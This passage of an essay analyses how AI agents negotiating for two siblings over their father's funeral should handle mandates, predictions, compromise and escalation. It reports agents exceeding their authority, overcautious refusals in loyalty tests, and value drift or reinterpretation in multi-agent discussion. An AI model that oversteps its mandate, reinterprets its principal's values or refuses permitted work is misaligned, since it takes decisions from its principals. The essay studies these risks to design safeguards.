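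LawShelf, which offers law courses, gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer on the phone with an opponent who is about to leave on a trip. The lawyer may choose how to continue the negotiation without first calling his client, but must promptly report what he did. By contrast, in *Makins v. District of Columbia* (2003), which LawShelf also describes, a lawyer's power to settle did not extend to an agreement that his client was not present to validate.

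Clients also cannot give away every decision. A court's 2001 *Memorandum of Decision* quotes a comment under which a lawyer may not ask a client to surrender the right to settle a case the lawyer might want to continue. The same rule applied to software would stop a company from using its terms of service to make users permanently give up control over settlements.

An agent built on the lawyers' model would first check whether its principal had reserved the decision, and would apply the escalation threshold only if not. Its standing permissions would lapse when circumstances changed. If Mara had authorised a Saturday service and her agent then learned that the cousins couldn't come that day, it would have to ask her again.

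Mediators, who help both sides without representing either, have less authority still. The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which the American Bar Association and two other professional bodies adopted in 2005, make self-determination their central principle, meaning that the parties must make free and informed choices about both the process and the outcome. A mediator must not undermine this to raise their settlement rate.

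These standards suit a neutral program that serves both siblings more than they suit an agent that serves only one. Such a program could propose a burial at which Tom reads out their father's letter, but either sibling could decline to discuss the matter through software. Rewarding the program for completed agreements would give it the incentive that the standards are meant to prevent.

### How far a general instruction reaches

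Mara may simply have told her agent to "arrange the funeral". Under agency law, which governs people who act for others, an agent's actual authority includes implied authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to require (Riedl and Desai, 2025, *AI Agents and the Law*). In the paper's example, a principal wants a document delivered by ten the next morning for at most 100 dollars. The agent may pay a courier 95 dollars rather than the postal service 75 if the post has been unreliable. A human agent who spends 150 dollars may have to cover the extra 50 personally.

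Implied authority lets an agent act on a prediction of what its principal wants. This is compatible with the argument, because the principal has already authorised the task and the agent uses the prediction only to work out what the instruction covers. Mara's agent can infer that it may order flowers. It is less clear whether it may choose between burial and cremation, since somebody has to decide before the funeral can take place. The safest reading is that a generally worded instruction covers routine steps but not choices so serious that the principal would expect to hear about them first.

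*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of legal work on AI agents, reports similar doubts from the legal scholar Noam Kolt. Kolt finds it hard to establish how much discretion a principal has given an AI agent. He also finds the duty to disclose material facts hard to apply, because it is unclear what an AI agent knows or ought to know.

Suppose the funeral director sends Mara's agent a forty-page file, and page 31 shows that her father bought a burial plot ten years ago. A human representative who read that page would have to tell her. The agent may have processed the page without connecting the plot to the dispute, particularly if it has been instructed to leave cremation alone. A mandate that withholds a decision from an agent should therefore still require the agent to report anything relevant to it.

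Agency law also relies on penalties that don't work on software. Riedl and Desai point out that human agents can face financial and even criminal liability for misconduct. They worry that an AI agent might favour the company that supplies it, such as by choosing a 450-dollar item over a 425-dollar one because the company has a deal with the seller. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that because an AI agent cannot owe its principal a duty of loyalty, the law must place that duty elsewhere, such as on the business that deploys the agent. Researchers can at least test AI agents for breaches, as *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) does for five of the duties a human agent owes.

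### Following instructions or using judgement

Political theorists have argued about how much discretion elected representatives should have. A delegate votes as constituents instruct, while a trustee uses independent judgement on their behalf. Edmund Burke made the classic case for the trustee in 1774, telling the voters of Bristol that a member of parliament who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would betray them. He also objected to letting people decide a question from three hundred miles away without having heard the arguments.

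In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin shows how the choice between these roles depends on the question. If an expert can find the correct answer, constituents lose little by leaving the question to that expert. The more the answer depends on constituents' own commitments, the stronger the case for consulting them. By this reasoning, Mara's agent should act as a trustee when judging whether the hearse is overpriced and as a delegate on cremation. Pitkin did not require representatives to follow every instruction, but she thought those who repeatedly went against people's wishes owed them a good explanation. For Mara's agent, that would mean keeping a record of its reasons that she could read.

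Burke's reasons for acting independently apply poorly to an agent with one principal. Bristol's voters disagreed among themselves and he couldn't consult them all, whereas Mara's agent can send her a message. The voters could also remove him, and he withdrew from the 1780 election when he saw that he would lose. Mara can dismiss her agent, but not in time to stop a cremation it has already arranged for her father. Burke's remark about distance applies better, because the agent has heard Tom's arguments and Mara may not have. That is a reason to send her those arguments along with the question.

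### What binds Mara once her agent has agreed

An agent that exceeds its mandate can still legally bind its principal. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, an agent has "ostensible authority" if the principal's words or conduct led a third party to believe the agent was authorized and the third party reasonably relied on that belief. If Mara told the funeral director that her agent was "handling everything", she might be bound by a cremation contract the agent made, even though she had privately told it to refuse cremation.

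The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) deals directly with software. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted it in 2024 and later published it with a guide, but it becomes law only where a state enacts it. Under article 5, a contract is not invalid solely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on a different procedure. A surprising result does not by itself prevent this attribution.

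So if Mara's agent confirmed a cremation with the funeral home, the confirmation would normally count as hers. Attribution doesn't decide whether she is liable, and she could still rely on ordinary contract law, such as the rules on mistake. States can also enact an optional article 8, which would stop the funeral home from relying on the confirmation if two conditions held:

- Mara could not reasonably have expected her agent to confirm a cremation.
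- The funeral home knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it.

She could probably satisfy both if she had told the director that her religion forbids cremation, but she would fail the second if the director knew nothing about her views. The first could also become harder to satisfy as people learn how often agents exceed their mandates, since users should arguably expect a well-known kind of failure.

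The law can allocate losses after a mistaken cremation, but it can't then give Mara's father a burial, so she would do better to prevent the mistake. She could agree with the funeral home at the outset that no cremation order counts as hers until she signs it in person. UNCITRAL's guide makes clear that the model law leaves such requirements for human involvement in force.

The guide also explains that article 5 avoids the word "decision" for what an automated system does, because the word could imply that the system has a will of its own. An agreement can therefore bind Mara even if she decided nothing. That works for a delivery of chairs, which calls for a simple legal rule about who bears the risk. But a binding agreement doesn't show that she consented to a cremation in the sense that matters to her religion.

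The model law focuses on trade, but Mara is a consumer. The European Law Institute adopted model rules for consumers' digital assistants in 2025 (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, working draft). An agreement between the siblings may not count as a contract, because courts often presume that relatives making family arrangements don't intend to create one.

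### The case for leaving it to the agent

People delegate partly to be spared painful decisions. Mara has just lost her father, and a message asking whether her agent may agree to his cremation could distress her. She might prefer to tell it, "I can't think about this. Do what you believe I would want." That would authorise the agent to act on its best prediction of her wishes.

Mara could also authorise a class of decisions in advance, such as anything her religious adviser approves. The broader the class, the less certain it is that she considered any particular case in it. Read literally, permission to "agree to whatever keeps the peace with Tom" covers cremation, but Mara may have been thinking about the music when she wrote it. If the agent could easily check with her, it should, for the same reason that lawyers lose a client's advance permission when circumstances change materially.

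A more difficult objection is that asking can produce a worse answer than predicting. If Mara replies at midnight, after ten other messages, her answer may reflect exhaustion more than her values. A program that has read twenty years of her letters might represent her better. But she can benefit from that prediction without giving up the decision. The agent could tell her that her reply seems to conflict with what she wrote to her cousin in March, and suggest that she sleep on it. It would have to consider overriding her only if the decision couldn't wait until morning, and even then it would be replacing an answer she had given.

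### Patients who cannot be asked

Medicine offers a test of what prediction can justify, because doctors regularly treat patients who can't make their own decisions. A surrogate, usually a relative, decides for them. Under the standard of substituted judgement, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that the surrogate ought to choose it.

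Surrogates are often wrong about the factual question of what a patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and the surrogates independently predicted their answers. Surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or when they had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

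*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), which discusses the same studies, reports that more than 90 percent of the situations involved treatment to save or sustain life. In one, people were asked to imagine being in a coma after a major stroke and unable to breathe without a machine. Nobody can check what patients in that state would want, so the 68 percent measures agreement about imagined illnesses. In later research on couples, described in *I Wish I Knew* (2025), planning for future care likewise didn't predict how well people knew their partner's preferences.

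Shalowitz and colleagues conclude that these results undermine the claim that surrogates' predictive ability justifies relying on them. One response would be to give authority to whoever predicts best. Funer and Hempeler describe a proposal to do this for patients without a legally authorised surrogate, by having an "autonomy algorithm" decide instead of relatives.

Alternatively, a surrogate's authority may never have depended on accuracy. A woman might appoint her husband knowing that he will sometimes guess wrong, because she trusts him and wants him to have a say. On this view, her appointment gives him authority that a more accurate stranger lacks. This fits the argument from authority, but a patient whose surrogate guesses wrong may get treatment she would have refused.

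*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes reducing that drawback by training a language model on a patient's emails, posts, medical records and similar material, then using it to predict which treatment the patient would choose. The paper proposes that the model advise surrogates and doctors, not replace them.

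The early evidence for such predictors is modest. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* tested a simpler program on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland, and its accuracy reached 70.6 percent, close to the surrogates' 68 percent, though the two figures come from different people answering different questions. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, cite a language model personalised from interviews that predicted a wide range of attitudes and preferences with about 85 percent accuracy. They add that this is close to how consistently people repeat their own answers after two weeks. No predictor can match every answer a person might give if some of those answers change within two weeks.

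In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, Annoni (2024) objects that following even a perfect prediction of a patient's preferences would not respect the patient's autonomy, because autonomy involves more than receiving the right treatment. He accepts that using predictors could relieve surrogates and honour the patient's identity, but considers these separate benefits. He also argues that if acting on presumed preferences respected autonomy, a doctor could respect a competent patient's autonomy while secretly giving them a placebo they would probably have preferred.

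In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) reply that this doesn't follow, because a competent person's current choice has priority over any prediction. For a patient who can no longer choose, they would look first to an advance directive and then to the values the patient held. They note that Annoni's demand for explicit, first-person consent would also rule out accepted practices such as emergency treatment of unconscious people.

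Earp and colleagues have the stronger case for unconscious patients, since a prediction based on the patient's values is better than ignoring those values. But their argument depends on the patient being unable to choose. Both sides agree that a competent person should decide, and Mara is competent and can be reached by phone. The medical case therefore supports an agent predicting its principal's choice only when the principal can't answer in time, not when asking is merely inconvenient.

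People may also want help with a decision while still making it themselves. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using predictors of patients' preferences. But a major theme was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how to make the decision. Earlier research had found strong support for predictors among patients. Patients and the surrogates with authority to decide for them may therefore disagree about how much a prediction should count.

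Prediction may be most useful before a decision is needed. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion to have the predictor fill in a draft advance directive, which the person could edit and approve while still competent. An agent could draft its mandate the same way. It might infer from Mara's letters that she would oppose cremation, write that into the draft and ask her to confirm it. If she read the draft and approved it, the agent would have her instruction and would no longer be relying on a guess.

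### A mandate for the funeral

Mara's mandate could cover the date and exclude cremation as follows:

| Matter | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Date | Agree to a Saturday service and pay Tom up to 150 dollars for it. Ask before offering between 150 and 300 dollars, and never offer more. |
| Flowers, music and reception | Decide alone, up to 1,500 dollars in total. |
| Cremation | Never agree to it. Refuse any offer that ties it to something else. |
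| New facts | Tell Mara the same day about anything that bears on her father's wishes or on the burial. |
| No reply | Never treat silence as agreement on cremation. |
| Changes | Ask again if circumstances change materially. Mara can withdraw any permission. |

Mara should also send the line about cremation to Tom and the funeral director, so that neither can reasonably believe her agent has authority to agree to cremation. Describing the line as a limit on what her agent may discuss reveals less about her position than saying she would never accept cremation.

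The wording still leaves gaps. Tom's agent might propose donating the body to a medical school, which would probably have it cremated afterwards. Mara's faith requires that her father be buried whole, so she could instead forbid anything that would prevent that. But her agent would then need to ask her whether the ban covers a post-mortem examination.

An agent can also help bring about a cremation without agreeing to one. It might book a funeral home that doesn't arrange burials, or let the deadline for buying a plot pass while it negotiates over the Saturday. The mandate should forbid any step that would make a burial impossible, and require a warning when a delay might do so. Mara's exception for a public-health order also needs care, because an agent that could decide whether such an order applied could get around the ban.

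Principals can't give an agent authority they don't have themselves. In England, for example, an executor named in the will generally has the right to decide what happens to the body. If the father had named his solicitor as executor, Mara could authorise her agent to argue for a burial but not to choose one.

If Tom gives his own agent the same mandate, but for burial instead of cremation, neither agent will have authority to agree on what happens to the body.

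## What can agents settle while the principles stay in dispute?

Even with those two mandates, the agents can arrange most of the funeral, because people who disagree about principles often agree about what to do. Mara wants a plain wooden coffin because her religion teaches simplicity in death, and Tom wants one because their father hated fuss. Their agents can order one without discussing either reason.

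### Agreeing on what to do but not why

People can agree on a particular result and leave open the theory that would justify it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement, in a 1995 article of that title. He was writing about judges, who must decide cases together even when they disagree about the foundations of the law. He argued that leaving those foundations out of a ruling makes it easier for the losing side to accept, because they can comply without renouncing their ideals.

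The main objection is that such an agreement gives no guidance when circumstances change. Suppose the funeral home runs out of plain coffins and offers an ornate one at the same price. Tom would take it, since waiting for another would be the kind of fuss his father disliked, but Mara would rather wait. If the agents record each sibling's reason with the order, they can at least identify when to ask the siblings again.

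In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006), the political scientists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer describe another level of agreement, which they call meta-consensus. People who disagree about a decision may still agree that the values on both sides are legitimate, that the disputed beliefs are credible, or that only certain options should be considered. Mara might accept that a parent's wish is a serious reason, and Tom might accept that a religious duty is one too. They might also agree to choose only between burial and cremation, which would rule out donating the body to a medical school.

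But meta-consensus doesn't produce a decision, and it can exclude a view that deserved consideration. If the agents drew up the list of options themselves and left one out, they would already have made part of the decision. Each sibling should therefore confirm the list.

Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), ask people to practise an "economy of moral disagreement", which means choosing the justification for their position that rejects the least of what the other side believes. Tom could defend cremation by saying that a parent's wishes should decide the matter, or by saying that religion has no place at a funeral, but the second argument also attacks Mara's faith. Mara could say that her religion forbids her to agree to a cremation, without adding that everyone who chooses one does wrong.

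But the mildest justification may not be sincere. If Tom believes that religion has no place at a funeral, an agent that offers only the milder argument misstates his position, and Mara may make concessions to a view he doesn't hold. His agent can suggest the milder wording, but should use it only if he confirms that it reflects his view.

In *Disagree and Commit*, Kampik and Nieves (2025) propose a way for agents to measure how far they agree, so that they can act together once they agree enough. In their example, three managers are choosing among three projects. One wants all three, one wants only the second and third, and one wants none. A manager's satisfaction with a plan is the share of the three projects that the plan includes or leaves out as the manager wanted. Choosing the second and third projects gives satisfactions of 2/3, 1 and 1/3, an average of 2/3.

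This measure would mislead the siblings' agents if it counted every matter equally. Suppose the funeral involves ten yes-or-no decisions and the siblings agree on all of them except cremation. A plan that includes cremation would match all of Tom's choices and 90 percent of Mara's, which looks like a very good agreement. Kampik and Nieves also calculate how much the agreement would improve if one value were absent, and agents could use this to find the value that prevents the siblings from agreeing. The siblings would still have to say how much that value matters.

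### Moves that leave the principle alone

The agents can begin by separating the matters that the siblings are willing to trade, such as the Saturday, and settling those.

Negotiators often settle ordinary matters first and leave the sacred ones for last. Atran and Axelrod (2008), in *Reframing Sacred Values*, argue that this only blocks compromise on the ordinary matters. In 1951, for example, Israel badly needed money but refused to consider any sum from West Germany until the German government publicly expressed contrition for the murder of European Jews. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer did so that September. Atran and Axelrod call his statement half-hearted, but it was enough to start a reconciliation, and Germany later paid reparations.

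Atran and Axelrod selected their historical cases to illustrate the argument, and the surveys they draw on compared different offers, not the order in which issues were negotiated. Still, the German case suggests a precaution. Before discussing the Saturday, Tom's agent could state that cremation remains for the siblings to decide and that no agreement about the date will count as a step towards it. Otherwise Mara may refuse every small agreement because she suspects that each one brings a cremation closer.

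Agents can also look for an option that violates neither principle. Tosunlu, Guillaume and Tsoukiàs (2023), in *Conflict Transformation and management*, suggest mapping how each party understands the conflict, then converting each map step by step into a tree of that party's values. The tree encourages people to think of new ways to serve a value instead of choosing among existing options. They used the method to generate new alternatives for each side of the Kurdish-Turkish conflict, but acknowledge that a tree leaves out some of what people know about a problem.

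Suppose the father's letter asks for cremation and for his ashes to be scattered on the lake where he used to fish. Tom's tree might have "honour our father" at the top, with "follow his instructions" and "let him rest by the lake" below it. An agent could propose a burial in a cemetery overlooking the lake. This would satisfy Mara completely. Whether it violates Tom's principle depends on whether he thinks he owes it to his father to follow the instructions exactly or only to respect the reason behind them. His agent can put the proposal to him but can't answer that question for him.

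Another option is to let each sibling decide part of the funeral. Mara could choose the prayers and Tom the eulogy, and neither would have to endorse the other's choice. This doesn't work for the body, because whoever decides what happens to it makes the whole disputed decision.

Taking turns works only for decisions that recur. The siblings could alternate who plans a yearly memorial, but they will hold their father's funeral only once. Mara could offer Tom the final say over their mother's funeral in return for burying their father, but that choice belongs to their mother.

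### Symbolic concessions and reframing

Ginges and colleagues found that symbolic concessions, which offer no material benefit, reduced anger among the moral absolutists they surveyed. Tom could make one by telling Mara, in front of the family, that he knows she is trying to do right by their father.

Atran and Axelrod asked Israeli and Palestinian leaders about such concessions in 2007. The leaders thought a symbolic concession was necessary before serious negotiations, but not sufficient. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected peace without a right of return for refugees, and did so more emphatically when the offer included aid. He said an apology would be important, "but only as a beginning". Tom's gesture might therefore persuade Mara to discuss the funeral with him, but he shouldn't expect her to accept cremation in return.

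Atran and Axelrod warn that an apology seen as insincere can be worse than none. In 2004 Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, apologised for the abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq but blamed it on a few soldiers. Many people in the Arab and Muslim world angrily dismissed the apology as insincere.

This is a particular problem for language models, which can produce a moving apology in seconds on behalf of someone who isn't sorry. But agents could help prepare an apology. Atran and Axelrod recommend trying one out through private channels first, and Germany negotiated its wording with the Jewish side before Adenauer spoke. Tom's agent could ask Mara's agent which phrases would hurt her, but Tom should apologize himself.

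The wording also determines how much Tom concedes. If he says burial is "what your faith requires", he recognises Mara's principle, but if he says it is "what God requires", he accepts the principle himself. An agent could easily miss the difference while polishing the sentence.

Money can accompany a symbolic gesture if it covers a real loss. Atran and Axelrod report that supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers accepted modest compensation for the bomber's family, which might have lost an earner and its home. The supporters found larger sums less acceptable, because these made the bomber seem to have acted for money. If the siblings chose burial, Tom might let Mara reimburse him for his lost deposit at the crematorium but resent another 5,000 dollars.

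Reframing goes further than a symbolic concession, because it keeps a value but changes how people apply it. Atran and Axelrod describe several ways to do this:

- People can use a value's ambiguity. The United States demanded Japan's "unconditional surrender" in 1945 but let the emperor keep his title.
- They can postpone a goal without abandoning it. The founder of Hamas offered Israel a renewable truce of ten years that would not amount to recognition.
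- They can give one value temporary priority over another. Abraham Lincoln was willing to delay the emancipation of slaves in order to save the Union.

Ambiguous wording might help the siblings agree on a funeral notice, since "laid to rest" can describe either a burial or a cremation, but the undertaker needs to know which to carry out. Postponing the decision is also of limited use, because the father's body cannot stay in the mortuary indefinitely and Mara's religion discourages delay.

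Atran and Axelrod wrote mainly about leaders reinterpreting values that they and their followers share. An agent that reinterprets its principal's value may replace that value with a different one. If the siblings' agents agreed that burying an urn counts as "burying him whole" because it would hold all the ashes, they would have approved a cremation while appearing to respect Mara's rule.

### Which moves an agent may complete

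An agent can complete a step alone if it has a mandate for that step, burial and cremation both remain possible afterwards, and neither sibling has to accept a new interpretation of their own principle. Each of the moves can pass or fail this test, depending on how the agent uses it:

| Move | What the agent may do alone | When it starts to decide the principle |
|---|---|---|
| Settle tradable matters | Book what both a burial and a cremation would need | A booking or missed deadline rules one of them out |
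| Look for a new option | Find options and explain them to its principal | The agent declares that an option satisfies its principal's principle |
| Divide responsibility | Assign the music, readings and reception | One sibling gets control over what happens to the body |
| Take turns | Arrange who plans each yearly memorial | The funeral itself counts as somebody's turn |
| Make a symbolic concession | Draft the words and test them in private | The agent makes the concession in its principal's name |
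| Reframe a principle | Suggest a new interpretation to its own principal | The agent acts on the new interpretation before its principal accepts it |

### Working out what the siblings would agree to

An agent could also try to predict what the siblings would accept if they bargained. This idea comes from contractualism, a family of moral theories that judge a decision by whether the people it affects would agree to it under fair conditions. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI system approximate the result of a negotiation among everyone affected, since a real one is usually too slow and expensive. The system would use more effort when accuracy matters more.

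To measure how good an agreement is, they suggest multiplying together each person's gain over having no agreement. For the siblings' Saturday, this product is

(300 − *p*) × (*p* − 100)

where *p* is Mara's payment. The product is largest at a payment of 200 dollars, when it is 10,000. At 120 dollars it is only 3,600, although the siblings' total gain is the same. Multiplying the gains therefore favours an even split.

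The agent then has to choose a method for finding an agreement. It can follow a rule that has worked in similar cases, simulate a negotiation between the parties, or have the parties negotiate in person. Levine and colleagues suggest choosing the method whose expected benefit most exceeds the resources it uses.

Suppose a rule is worth 60 points, minus 1 for the effort of applying it, while a simulation is worth 64, minus 10 for the effort of running it. The rule is better, by 59 points to 54. If the stakes are ten times higher and the effort stays the same, the simulation is better, by 630 to 599.

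The designer must choose the units carefully, because the product of two people's gains is in squared dollars while the cost is in dollars. Switching from dollars to cents would multiply the product by 10,000 but the cost by only 100, which could change the method the agent selects.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on 240 situations that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner can't be reached. In the easy half, following the usual rule gave the right answer. In the hard half, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person it protected. Models told to follow rules wrote little but did poorly on the hard cases. Models told to simulate a bargain were nearly perfect on both halves but wrote the most. When the prompt let them choose, models mostly used rules for the easy cases and simulated a bargain more often for the hard ones.

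The researchers wrote the cases and used contractualist reasoning to decide which answers counted as right. The experiment therefore shows that models can reason this way and adjust their effort, but not that the reasoning gives morally correct answers.

The hard cases also differ from the siblings' dispute because the owner of a protected file might be glad that somebody opened it, while Mara would not be glad of a cremation. A simulated bargain could recommend cremation only if the agent first treated her principle as a gain or loss that something else could offset. Levine and colleagues themselves say that actual bargaining matters most in new situations where several parties need a definite agreement. The siblings' agents could reasonably simulate a bargain to decide who should bring the flowers, but not to choose between burial and cremation.

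### Training models to reach agreement

A developer could instead train models to resolve such conflicts, as *Learning to Negotiate* describes. Its 1,100 dilemmas, generated by a language model, range from which patient should get a hospital's last ventilator to how to deal with a colleague who takes credit for shared ideas. In each training dialogue, the model Qwen3-14B negotiated with a frozen copy of itself that had an opposing objective. Both were also told to promote "collective agency", which the paper defines as a combination of knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality.

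The models had up to seven rounds to agree on a concrete plan. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether they had agreed and scored the plan from zero to five for collective agency. A dialogue without an agreement scored zero. Training then made the models more likely to produce messages like those that had led to high scores.

The share of test negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91 to 97 percent, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, judged which answers resolved the conflict better. With the usual random sampling, it preferred the trained model to the original in 63 percent of the comparisons where it reached a consistent verdict. A version trained for collective agency without negotiation won only 42 percent against the original, so practice at negotiating seems to have helped.

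The training gave better plans higher scores, and the instructions told the judge to reject vague agreements and cases where one side gave in unwillingly. But reaching no agreement always earned the lowest possible score, and the instructions counted agreeing to disagree or postponing the decision as failures. A plan that scored two out of five therefore earned more than a well-justified refusal. If the siblings' agents correctly concluded that only Mara and Tom could choose between burial and cremation, they would score zero.

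The researchers acknowledge that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise, and suggest measuring how well a solution serves both objectives. The score was also unreliable. When GPT-5.2 rescored 100 of the dialogues, its scores matched GPT-4o-mini's only 28 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.24.

In one test dilemma, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which somebody else is in prison. One agent had to protect confidentiality and the other to pursue justice for the prisoner. The trained model's answer was to guide the client towards confessing voluntarily, on the grounds that this would ensure the prisoner's exoneration. This is a sensible first step, but if the client refuses, the therapist faces the original dilemma again.

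A developer could reduce the pressure to agree by giving a justified referral to the principals a score of, say, three. The model would then have reason to settle only if it expected a plan to score higher. But it might learn to refer every difficult question, so the judge would need to check whether the agents could have settled each one themselves.

### How discussion changes a model's moral judgement

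Models can change their moral judgements through discussion even when nobody trains them to agree. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models a set of moral dilemmas. Each model rated how acceptable an action was on a seven-point scale, first alone and then in a group with one or two copies of itself. The copies discussed each dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgement, and then gave their ratings privately.

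Groups of models were more willing than individual models to accept directly harming one person to benefit many, such as by pushing someone to their death to save five others. Averaged across the models, discussion raised the odds of a higher acceptability rating by about 80 percent. Discussion made no significant difference when the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch that would kill one person to save several.

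Groups of people shift in the same direction, which a recent study attributes to greater attention to consequences. The models varied more. GPT-4.1, for instance, seemed to become more willing to break a moral rule when doing so produced the best outcome, although the statistical evidence for this was weak.

None of these models represented anyone or had instructions to protect a particular value, so the effect may differ in size for bargaining agents. Its direction is still worrying, because two agents discussing how much a quick agreement would help the whole family could start to treat everyone else's relief as outweighing Mara's religious rule.

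The format of the discussion matters too. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated who was at fault in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. The models either answered simultaneously and then read each other's answers, or answered in turn.

When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3 percent of disputes, while the other two changed theirs in 28 to 41 percent. When they took turns, GPT-4.1 tended to follow whichever model had spoken first. Its debates with Claude ended in the first round nearly 90 percent of the time when Claude spoke first, but about 40 percent of the time when GPT-4.1 did.

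These are older models that don't reason at length before answering, and newer ones may behave differently. But if the siblings' agents behaved like these models, the outcome could depend on whose agent spoke first or whose model was less likely to change its answer. Having both agents state their positions before reading each other's would remove the effect of speaking order, but the more persistent model would still have an advantage.

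Sachdeva and van Nuenen also compared the values the models cited. The overlap grew by 30 to 60 percent in debates that moved from disagreement to consensus, but by only 6 to 17 percent when the models never agreed. In an incompletely theorized agreement, by contrast, each party keeps its own reasons. Mara's agent should be able to agree on a plain coffin without adopting Tom's reason for wanting one, and its later decisions should still follow Mara's reasons.

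A single check may not detect a shift in values. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* tracked models in groups that included members with extreme values.

According to this 2026 paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had moved almost as far towards those values as three other models after one round, but it later largely reverted. In a simulated financial crisis, by contrast, the models kept drifting through all five rounds. A developer who tested an agent after a single round could therefore overestimate its final drift in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

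Agents can also drift from their principals' instructions without changing their minds about a principle. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents that keep adapting to each other can gradually change their shared interpretation of a task until it no longer matches what the principal meant. This may happen even if each agent reasons correctly from the messages it has. The siblings' agents might begin with "buried whole", reword it as "buried with dignity", and end with "a dignified farewell", which allows cremation. To catch this, each agent should compare the final terms with its principal's original words rather than with the previous message.

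### A compromise that represents neither sibling

Suppose the agents agree to cremate the father and bury his ashes in a religious cemetery. Each agent can report that its principal got half of what they wanted. But Mara's religion forbids cremation, and Tom wants to honor their father's request that his ashes go into the lake. The agents have compromised between the siblings' stated wishes in a way that violates both siblings' principles.

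Mara and Tom could still choose this compromise themselves, perhaps because each would rather give something up than lose the other. It would then represent them, because they would have decided the sacrifice was worth making. When their agents choose it for them, neither sibling has made that decision. A compromise misrepresents both principals when each agent gives up something its principal never agreed to give up, even if the two losses are equal.

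It can also happen because the agents misrepresented their principals from the start. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, gave language models about 1,200 personas based on respondents to the World Values Survey. The personas discussed topics such as the retirement age and water limits for farmers in roughly 4,000 conversations. More than half failed to express their assigned values from the outset, while only 2 to 7 percent drifted away from them later. If two agents each had an independent 50 percent chance of failing this way, both would represent their principals correctly only a quarter of the time.

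That figure is probably too pessimistic for the siblings. Atif and colleagues summarised each person's values as high, medium or low on two broad scales, such as traditional versus secular. An explicit ban on cremation is much easier to follow than a summary like that. But many of a principal's values are never stated as explicit rules, and for those the agent has to rely on a general impression of the person.

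The agents can check a proposed compromise by having each sibling read the terms in plain words, without a summary of how fair they are. Mara should see "your father will be cremated" before she sees "his ashes will rest in a religious cemetery". Her agent should also be able to explain why she might accept, using reasons she has given and not just the fact that Tom is giving up as much as she is.

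Making agents firmer would prevent some bad compromises, but it would also lead to more unnecessary refusals. Li and Shi tested 13 models on their loyalty to a principal and found that some refused too much. Their prompting and training methods reduced either harmful disclosures or unnecessary refusals, but increased the other. An agent that protects Mara's principle by refusing anything connected with the funeral would block a cremation, but it would also turn down the plain coffin that both siblings want.

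## How should a dispute be handed back to several humans?

Neither sibling can overrule the other, so asking Mara and Tom separately may only confirm that they disagree. They need to know what happens in that case, preferably before they start to argue.

### Five routes and their order

The agents would normally try these routes in order:

1. Each agent asks its own principal. This takes a few minutes and ends the dispute if one sibling is willing to give way.
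2. The siblings talk to each other. The conversation may be painful, but they can agree to things that neither agent has authority to propose.
3. A mediator helps them talk, without imposing a result, because the parties must decide for themselves.
4. An arbiter decides. The siblings give up control over the result, and they must first agree on who the arbiter is.
5. A default that they set in advance applies. This is cheap, but it comes last because it ignores anything they have learned along the way.

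Ury, Brett and Goldberg (1988), in *Designing an Effective Dispute Resolution System*, recommend trying cheaper procedures before more expensive ones. The parties first try to reconcile their interests. If that fails, they determine who is right, for example through arbitration, with a contest of power, such as a strike, only as a last resort. Each stage should include a way back to negotiation, such as a cooling-off period or an advisory ruling. For example, a solicitor might tell Mara and Tom that a court would probably leave the choice to the executor named in their father's will. They could then resume talking, knowing the likely outcome if the talks failed.

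This advice came from the American coal industry. In *The Problems with Process Bias*, a review of the three researchers' book, Westbrook (1989) describes a Kentucky mine that had 27 wildcat strikes in two years. After the researchers redesigned its procedures, strikes fell to about the industry norm. Ury had also played pool with the local union president and spent three days underground to win the miners' trust. Westbrook thinks this may have mattered as much as the new procedures.

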